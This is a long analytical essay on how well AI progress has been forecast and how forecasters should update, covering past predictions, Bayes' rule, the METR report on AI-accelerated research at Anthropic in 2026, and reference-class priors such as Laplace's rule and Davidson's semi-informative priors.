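Hinton, who led the Toronto group behind the ImageNet network of 2012, also said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He was right that the software would improve, and it now reads some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals went on hiring them, so a medical student who took his advice would have made a mistake. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images and got the timing wrong.

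The driverless-car forecasts failed more plainly. The technology reached one city close to the promised date, but not in the promised numbers. Google's sister company Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their driverless technology, in 2022. Tesla started its first robotaxi service in 2025, with a small number of cars and a human monitor in each.

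The dispute over Amodei's prediction is mostly about what "the code" means. jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked it "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. A commenter replied that lines are the natural way to measure an amount of code. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also judged in late 2025 that the prediction had not come true. At Anthropic, the published share of merged code written by AI was over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Amodei was too early, but by then someone who had dismissed his prediction as absurd would have been further from the truth.

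Even if the prediction had come true on time, it would have meant less than it seemed to. Redwood notes that Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that Claude made them only 20–40% faster, though it was probably already writing most of the code they committed at the time.

A list of famous quotations is a poor sample, because people repeat the boldest predictions and the worst failures. jessicata's yearly list is broader, but jessicata warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect AI to impress. Of 11 predictions about 2025 on the list, eight were overestimates. One was a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year, and another was that a new AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of development. The only clear underestimate was jessicata's own, about a word puzzle. The list is good evidence that confident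 public predictions come true too rarely, but weak evidence of what most people expected.

Company revenue is the main exception among practical effects. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey contributed to the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. According to Todd, superforecasters on the institute's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July.

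Forecasters have also overestimated public reaction. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. AI's practical effects don't always arrive long after its abilities. Companies can buy a useful product within weeks, while replacing a profession requires many other people to change how they work.

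### Scenarios and yearly lists

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it tells a connected story. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, compared its early chapters with events and at first concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised this to about 75%. Todd cites an update from the group that gives 70–90%.

An event that *AI 2027* places two years after its publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace, 32 months at 75%, and about 27 months at 90%. By that measure, *AI 2027* has overestimated the speed of progress but has been much closer than most forecasts from early 2025, and Todd considers it one of the most accurate.

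An average pace hides errors in both directions. For example, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The grading also covers only the early events, which were easier to predict. The scenario's most dramatic claims depend on AI taking over AI research and speeding up progress enormously. If that doesn't happen, later events could fall far behind schedule even though the early ones came nearly on time.

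Even Redwood's careful, sceptical post underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025, it argued that Anthropic's timeline required progress far above the trend, which pointed to an 80% time horizon of about three hours at the end of 2026. AI reached three hours in May 2026, more than seven months early, though that doesn't make Anthropic's timeline right.

The State of AI Report (2026) is a long annual review of the field. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the next edition grades. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

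Neither rate is good evidence of calibration, because the predictions came without probabilities. A success rate of 48% would be excellent for events that each had a one in five chance and poor for events that were nearly certain. Most of the predictions were about fairly unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Among the predictions made up to 2024, counting half credit, those about what companies would build and sell scored highest, at 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38% each. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so one different verdict would change either score substantially.

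The authors say they got the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 export controls centred on chips.

They also grade their own predictions. Of the ten they made in 2025, they scored two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, so their success rate is 20% or 70% depending on whether partial hits count. They limit their leeway by never changing the original wording and by publishing a reason for each verdict. The AI Futures Project and Todd also judged their own work. Even honest self-graders can choose the reading of a vague prediction that suits them, so the contests with fixed questions deserve more weight.

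### Dates that nobody can score yet

This record does not directly test forecasts of human-level AI for dates still in the future. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2060 as their median year for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test and do well on difficult questions, programming problems and an Atari game. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that their 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046.

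A partial test will come by 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, but only five experts answered.

The same forecasters contradicted themselves when questions were worded differently. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They also gave a slightly higher chance to an economic boom caused by AI before 2070 than to any boom of that size before 2100, which is impossible if the second category includes the first. These contradictions suggest that many of them had no settled view that a later result could confirm or refute.

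Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term dates to trust either. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the scored questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

Anthropic's forecast is the next prominent one to fall due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood gave this about a 6% chance and proposed counting it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not do AI research with almost no human help. METR found that in October 2026 AI was still mostly helping Anthropic's researchers, not replacing them. This makes the forecast look unlikely to come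 true, but its deadline has not passed.

| What people predicted | Usual error | Size of the error | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | From almost none to 38 percentage points | Good, with fixed rules and several groups, though the tests overlap |
| Research mathematics | Too low | Decades, if OpenAI's proof is right | Weak until mathematicians check the proof |
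| Milestones, 2016 survey | No clear direction | Usually a few years | Moderate, because judges disagree |
| Milestones, 2022 survey | Too late | Four to ten years for ChatGPT's five milestones | Moderate, for the same reason |
| AI company revenue | Too low | Actual revenue almost double the forecast for 2025 | Moderate, but from only a few years |
| Jobs and driverless cars | Too early | Five years or more | Weak, because people mostly quote famous failures |
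| AI-written code | Too early | At least several months | Weak, because the wording was vague |
| *AI 2027*, early chapters | Too early | Events at 65–90% of the predicted pace | Weak to moderate, graded by its authors |
| State of AI Report's yearly lists | Often too early | A third missed outright | Moderate, graded by its authors in public |
| Human-level AI at a future date | Unknown | Unknown | None until the dates pass or such a system arrives |

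## How far one new result should move a forecast

We can't score a forecast of human-level AI until its date arrives, but we can examine how the forecaster revises it. Some critics say forecasters overreact, bringing their dates forward after every striking release. Others say forecasters revise too late, long after the evidence was public. Both complaints assume there is a right amount to revise a forecast, and probability theory offers a way to calculate it.

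### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if human-level AI is near / chance of the result if it is far)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, and a model then masters a hard new benchmark. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if human-level AI will arrive by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't. Her odds therefore triple from 0.25 to 0.75, raising her forecast from 20% to about 43%.

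Only the ratio between the two chances matters. If she had put them at 3% and 1%, the result would have surprised her, but she should still have ended up at 43%. A result that was equally unlikely either way shouldn't change her forecast, even if it gets a lot of news coverage.

A result that a forecaster already expected should move her very little. Suppose she thinks a forecast has a 20% chance of being right. Because the benchmark's scores were climbing and looked likely to continue, she gave the new result a 95% chance if the forecast is right and an 85% chance if it is wrong. When the result appears, her probability for the forecast should rise to about 22%. If it had failed to appear, she should have dropped to about 8%, since she had given that outcome a 5% chance if the forecast is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong.

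GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 was close to what a forecaster could have predicted from earlier results. The best score had risen from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, and extending that rise in log-odds for six more weeks gives about two-thirds. Two scores are too few to predict from with confidence, so a sensible forecaster would still have learned something from Astra's, but most of the new information was in the earlier rise.

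Forecasters can also count the same evidence several times. If results on three benchmarks each favour early human-level AI by three to one, multiplying the ratios gives 27 to one and raises our forecaster's estimate from 20% to 87%. That is correct only if the results are independent, meaning that once she knew whether human-level AI was near, learning one result wouldn't help her guess the others. Usually a single better model produces all three, so the second and third add little to the first.

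Estimating the two chances honestly is hard, and a written record of earlier expectations helps. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected AI's 50% time horizon on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now puts it at about 20 times as long, and possibly well over 100. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's, and he sees no sign that this gap is growing fast. His record shows that he was wrong about one kind of task, which is much more useful than a general feeling that AI has surprised him.

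### Changes that a forecaster can see coming

Before the expected result arrived, our forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that human-level AI was near. She gave the result a 95% chance of appearing if human-level AI was near and an 85% chance if it wasn't, or 87% overall. She knew that seeing the result would raise her 20% to about 22%, and that not seeing it would lower it to about 8%. The average of those two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is the 20% she started with.

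Whatever the evidence, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is, because today's probability should already include whatever she expects to learn. She can still expect to change her mind, and even think a rise more likely than a fall, as it was here. But the possible fall must then be larger than the possible rise to balance it.

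The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. He noticed that people often accept in the abstract that very powerful AI may be coming, but become worried only when they can see and use an impressive system. If they expect such systems to appear and know they will be more worried then, they should be more worried already. Carlsmith's argument about danger applies equally well to dates. Someone who says "2045, though I'm sure I'll say 2035 once the next few models are out" should already forecast a date close to 2035.

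The rule also limits how often a forecaster can expect to become convinced. A person who gives an event a 5% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day give it 50%. If she did, those cases alone would bring her average future forecast above 5%.

Dates need more care than probabilities, because a median date can move predictably without any mistake. If an event has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, provided that it hasn't happened yet, the median wait is 20 years. After a year without the event, the median wait is still 20 years, so the median date is a year later. A forecaster who kept saying "20 years away" would be right every time. Her small, predictable delays would be balanced by the small chance each year that the event happens and the date moves much earlier. Following the probability of one event by one fixed deadline is a better way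 to tell whether someone is reacting correctly.

### The test of Augenblick and Rabin

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this reasoning into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

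Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, where the average of q is p. The average squared change is then the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). When we average this, the p and q terms cancel because they are equal on average, which also leaves the average of q² minus p².

People should change their minds a lot only if they end up knowing a lot more. Someone who swings back and forth and stays unsure is probably overreacting, while someone who becomes nearly certain through many tiny steps in the same direction is probably reacting too little at each step.

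Take a forecaster whose probability for human-level AI by some fixed year goes from 0.30 to 0.15 after a disappointing release, then to 0.35 and 0.60 after two impressive ones:

- movement: 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.25² = 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.125
- uncertainty at the start: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21
- uncertainty at the end: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The forecaster's movement was 0.125, and her uncertainty rose by 0.03. On average, that much movement should come with a 0.125 fall in uncertainty. This looks like overreaction, but one path is weak evidence of it, because the equality holds only on average. A perfectly rational forecaster could have taken exactly this path if the first result was misleading and the next two corrected it.

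A fair test needs many questions. If 100 unrelated questions all started at 30% and have since been settled, their total movement should be about 21. A total of 40 would be hard to explain by bad luck. Forecasts about AI rarely meet these conditions, because one surprising model can move all of them at once and the questions about human-level AI are still open.

### Researchers and Metaculus users

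Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for the full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, but that timing alone doesn't show that researchers overreacted to them.

These shifts look much smaller as probabilities. If we assume a constant yearly chance of arrival that matches each median, the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2030 rose from about 14% to 18%. The chance of full automation by 2030 rose from about 4% to 5%, so moving the median by 48 years changed the probability by only about one percentage point. The assumption is crude, but it fits the 2023 survey's other answers reasonably well. Respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming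 humans at every task by 2027, and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Even weak evidence can move the median by decades when people spread their probability over a century.

The researchers had good reason to move their forecasts that much, because ChatGPT had shown that several of their 2022 forecasts were years too late, so the shift looks more like a late correction than an overreaction. Part of it may also come from a change in who answered, because the 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents. Todd cites a date of about 2054 from a December 2024 survey, but that date was for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, so it can't serve as a third point in this series.

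Metaculus users have moved their forecasts further over a longer period. Their median date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2036, as of February 2021, to April 2027, as of August 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that the expected wait on Metaculus's questions has fallen from 50 years to five, even for the definition that includes robotics. Such a long run in one direction suggests that users kept correcting too late. But the evidence could also have kept surprising people who were reasoning well, and many of the users were different people by the end.

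Since August 2025 the movement has been much less regular. The "weakly general" median moved six months later by the end of October 2025 and then six weeks earlier over the following year, while the median for "general AI" moved two and a half years earlier. It makes sense that the forecast for the harder question moved more, because progress on unfamiliar problems and long projects removes doubts about general AI. Passing the easier test may have been delayed by obstacles that a better model doesn't remove, such as the need for somebody to organise the Turing test.

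In August 2025, Metaculus users gave "weakly general AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 19 April 2027. Interpolating between the quartiles of their October 2026 forecast gives about 40% for the same deadline. Their confidence fell during a year of very fast progress, apparently because so much of the time had passed without a qualifying system. This change alone can't show whether they overreacted. The movement (the squared change in probability) is 0.10² = 0.01, and uncertainty, p(1 − p), also fell by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The two are always equal for a single step away from 50%, whatever its size.

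### Bond yields around model releases

Investors have more reason than survey respondents to react correctly, because mistakes cost them money. They rarely publish forecasts of human-level AI, but long-term interest rates should contain a trace of one. In a standard economic model, ignoring uncertainty about growth:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth

Here γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. If γ is 1, a new 1% chance that growth will be 20 percentage points faster raises expected growth, and therefore the interest rate, by about 0.2 points. Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less when they may not live to spend their savings.

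In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found large movements, mostly in long-term bonds. Yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks on ordinary Treasury bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. Under the paper's model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, whether extinction or an economy of abundance.

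These results give no evidence that investors rushed to expect human-level AI after each release. The direction in which yields moved could still make sense, because an impressive model might disappoint investors who had hoped for a bigger advance, just as our forecaster should become less confident when an expected result fails to appear. Yields didn't return to their old level within a few weeks, so there is no sign of a brief panic that investors soon reversed.

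The study is only moderate evidence. The two years it covers had few major releases, and inflation figures and central bank decisions also move yields over several weeks. Its economic model treats the whole economy as one person with consistent expectations, and real bond traders may not have been thinking about transformative AI at all. The study also ends before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, which changed many other people's minds.

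### The AI Futures Project before November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts unusually often and explained why each time. Its authors forecast several milestones, and it is easy to confuse them:

- an automated coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
- a superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI;
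- a top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

In 2025 the group forecast a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher bar than the automated coder. These are the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the project's authors:

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
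| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's forecast became bolder between April 2026 and METR's report. His predicted date hardly changed, but the later forecast was for a harder milestone, as the second column shows.

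News about AI played only a small part in the first big revision. The December 2025 post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pushed its forecast date for full automation of coding back by three to five years, mainly because the authors had improved their model of how AI helps with AI research. They said this had changed their views more than anything that had happened in AI since April. Kokotajlo felt automated coders couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the new model. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this kind of revision, because it assumes the forecaster has already worked out what her evidence implies.

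In the next update, in April 2026, the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had published a better task set and results for new models, and the authors now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His change reflects a judgement about how far away the goal is, not a measurement of how fast AI is improving, and a single exciting model can easily distort such a judgement.

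In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed their dates. They had added two new ways of estimating when coding would be automated, from company revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and felt somewhat more confident as a result. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The group also said that its forecasts now assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Some of them had already assumed this, while others hadn't thought much about it, so a small part of any shift since then may only reflect the new condition.

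Over the whole period, the forecasters' dates moved later, then earlier, then earlier again. The first move came mostly from a change in the model, so the news itself moved their dates in a fairly consistent direction. This weakens the charge of overreaction that a critic could make because the pattern resembles the path from 0.30 to 0.60.

### November 2026

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would follow before 2028. Lifland wrote separately that his median for the superhuman researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within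 three to 12 months.

The forecasters named METR's report as the largest single influence. From METR's findings, they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They estimated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although they had earlier found that the scenario's other predictions were behind schedule.

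They then estimated the date for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability index point on research | July or December 2027 |
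| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the August model and keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on the same few measurements from one company. Agreement between methods had also made the group more confident in August, less than three months before the model failed.

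Keeping only the simulations that match an observation is a way of applying Bayes' rule by computer, but fewer than one in 25 matched here, even in the most aggressive version. The model gave so little chance to what happened that it may be wrong, and its remaining simulations may be a poor guide to next year. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later than February.

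The filter also treats METR's estimate as certain, though METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller gain, its contribution would be about 1.24, not 1.7. Someone who really gave a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance in August, and now gives it 80%, must think METR's report was about 100 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. A report with such a wide range, and with most of its evidence redacted, can't be that decisive. It is more reasonable to conclude that the 4% was far too low.

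Changing the forecast of the date itself requires weaker evidence. Suppose Lifland had given a superhuman researcher a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and moved to 55%. His odds would have risen from 0.25 to 1.22, so he would only need to think the new evidence was about five times as likely if such a system was coming by then as if it wasn't. That is a strong but not outlandish claim for evidence that arrived mostly in one week.

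### Whether the evidence was already available

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but should have come months earlier. He pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. People inside the companies had been loudly saying that progress was speeding up. Mowshowitz had believed them and made only minor changes in November. He wrote in a later post that many of the others seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously".

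This example applies Carlsmith's argument to a particular week. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 at 55% if METR's report confirmed the companies' claims, and at 15% if it contradicted them. If she thought METR was 60% likely to confirm the claims, her forecast before the report should have been 39%. A forecast of 20% would make sense if she gave confirmation a one in eight chance.

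One in eight seems too low for a claim that Anthropic had published twice and that its staff had no obvious reason to invent. But METR's report was different evidence from Anthropic's statements. Anthropic had an interest in looking successful, and its figures described how much faster its models were improving, not how much of this came from AI. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz is right that part of the news was already known, but some of it was probably new, since it surprised well-informed people with different starting points.

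He also worried that some people were now going too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than AI Futures did, even though he had been quicker to accept the evidence.

Some reactions went much further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls this an outlier and notes that the people most worried about such risks are a small, closely connected group. If a dozen of them change their minds in the same week, after reading the same report and one another's posts, that should count as fewer than a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

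### The case for a smaller move

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but two weeks later he thought that people, himself included, had changed their views too quickly. His first objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this will quickly produce an AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be much harder to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to drop that doubt.

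The AI Futures forecasts show how much depends on this step. If a forecaster gave a 60% chance to a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance to an AI that dominates top experts arriving before 2028, that would imply about a five-in-six chance that the second follows within months if the first arrives in 2027. METR's evidence is mainly relevant to the 60% estimate.

Tadepalli suggests that faster growth in the computing power used for experiments could also help explain the speed-up, a possibility METR did not rule out. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks this very likely happened, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. He expects it to explain about as much of the speed-up as AI's help does.

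His last argument about the cause concerns the employees' reports. He and others had used Anthropic's informal polls to show that AI's help could explain the whole speed-up, with AI making each researcher about seven times as fast. By his calculation, Anthropic should then be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, before giving up its best models. In OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, the median answers were only 40% of staff or 30% of computing power. On the same assumptions, those answers imply that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and the company's overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

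The comparison is informative but not quite fair. Tadepalli says that OpenAI's researchers were comparing the best agents with GPT-5.2, a good model from late 2025, so their answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 would have given them. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little larger than 1.12. Google DeepMind's record gives his view some further support. The company has caught up on public benchmarks although its internal models were supposedly weaker, which would be odd if help from strong internal models now decided who leads.

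Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, separates two conclusions that many people drew together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence strongly supports earlier dates for the full automation of AI research. It supports an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point, only moderately. He divides the feedback loop into three steps:

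- better AI does more research work, and this effect is much stronger than he had thought;
- more research work adds up to more research effort overall, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments gets in the way;
- more effort produces better AI, which seems somewhat easier than he had thought.

Davidson changed his mind least about the second step. If AI's work has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power clearly doesn't block all gains, contrary to what some economists had suggested. But the shortage could still start to matter later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. His third step also addresses part of Tadepalli's objection. If AI's help didn't cause the speed-up, something else made progress easier, so anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to become more optimistic about at least one step.

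Tadepalli's remaining complaint is that people revised their forecasts in a suspiciously one-sided way. A forecaster who treats a speed-up at Anthropic as evidence for early automation must treat the lack of one elsewhere as evidence against it. OpenAI published its own figures on 18 November, and Mother Jones reports that the company's progress had sped up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one.

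Suppose that after METR's report our forecaster put the probability of a superhuman researcher coming in 2027 at 55%. She might think OpenAI had a 40% chance of finding so little acceleration if one was coming that year, and a 70% chance if it wasn't. Her odds then fall from 1.22 to 0.70, and her probability to about 41%. Other people would choose other numbers, but they would stay at 55% only if they thought OpenAI's result was equally likely either way.

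## How to correct a forecast by the past record

Bayes' rule shows how far to move a probability, but a forecaster still needs a starting point. Many people start from the past record. They look at how similar cases turned out and adjust the new forecast to match, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Someone who compares a new prediction of human-level AI with Simon's and Minsky's will move the predicted date later, while someone who compares it with recent predictions of benchmark scores, most of which were too cautious, will move it earlier.

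### Reference classes

Forecasters call this method reference-class forecasting, and the group of past cases is the reference class. Suppose a software team expects to finish a project in six months. If similar projects usually took twice as long as planned, an outsider should expect this one to take about a year, however convincing the schedule looks. The team has planned for the problems it can foresee, but unforeseen problems also delayed the past projects.

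The method can fail when the past cases differ from the new one in an important way, are too few, or were chosen for being memorable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has all three problems. The website logs the "loudest public predictions about AI", and by September 2026 five of its 11 predictions had a verdict. The only one to come true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

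Even if these five were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The one successful prediction was about a test, while three of the four failed ones were about people's work, so a forecaster shouldn't use the overall rate of 20% to correct a prediction about a maths contest. A narrower class of predictions would be more relevant but might contain only one or two cases. There is no formula for this trade-off, so it helps to try several classes and see how much the answers differ.

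### Laplace's rule

Nobody has built human-level AI, so its success rate so far is zero, which is no use as a forecast. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to do in such cases. He imagined knowing nothing about the sun except how often it had risen, and asked how likely it was to rise tomorrow. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any observations, every value of that chance is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is then:

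(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the past record. For one success in five attempts, it gives 2/7, or about 29%.

People usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed trial, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance that it doesn't arrive in the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance that it arrives within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

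The answer depends heavily on when the count begins:

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First digital computers | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 3.6% | 27% |
| 2012 | Deep learning took off | 6.3% | 40% |

A later start gives a higher probability because it leaves out earlier failures. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the failure of hand-written rules is not evidence about neural networks, but the forecasting rule can't show whether they are right.

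### Davidson's refinement

A more basic fault of Laplace's rule is that it makes early success too likely, and its forecasts depend on the length chosen for a trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the rule would have required the researchers at Dartmouth to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. If they had counted months instead of years as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

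Davidson replaces the 50% with a much lower chance for the first year, which he estimates from several reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the missing failures, he gives such a project a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300 in the first year.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. There have been perhaps two, which suggests less than 1/130 a year.
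- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve an open one at a rate of about 1/170 a year.

The data on conjectures are the best of the three, but Davidson trusts them least, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settles on a first-year chance of 1/300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). When he was writing, this gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

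Someone who starts with low expectations also changes them less after a failure. In Davidson's example, a traveller sees ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she had expected rain on half of all days, she should now expect it on one day in 12. If she had expected it on one day in 50, she should now expect it on one in 60. For the same reason, the start date matters much less in Davidson's method. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises his 2036 figure from 4.2% to 4.8%, while under Laplace's rule the figure rises from 20% to 43%.

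Counting calendar years gives 1960 the same weight as 2030, although AI research now uses far more people and computers. Davidson therefore also tries counting each 1% increase in the total research done, which gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system gives 15%. He averages the three methods, with some weight on the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate is 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

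The choice of reference classes still matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) stresses. If each calendar year counts as one trial, a first-year chance of 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/50 gives 12%. Davidson calls his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

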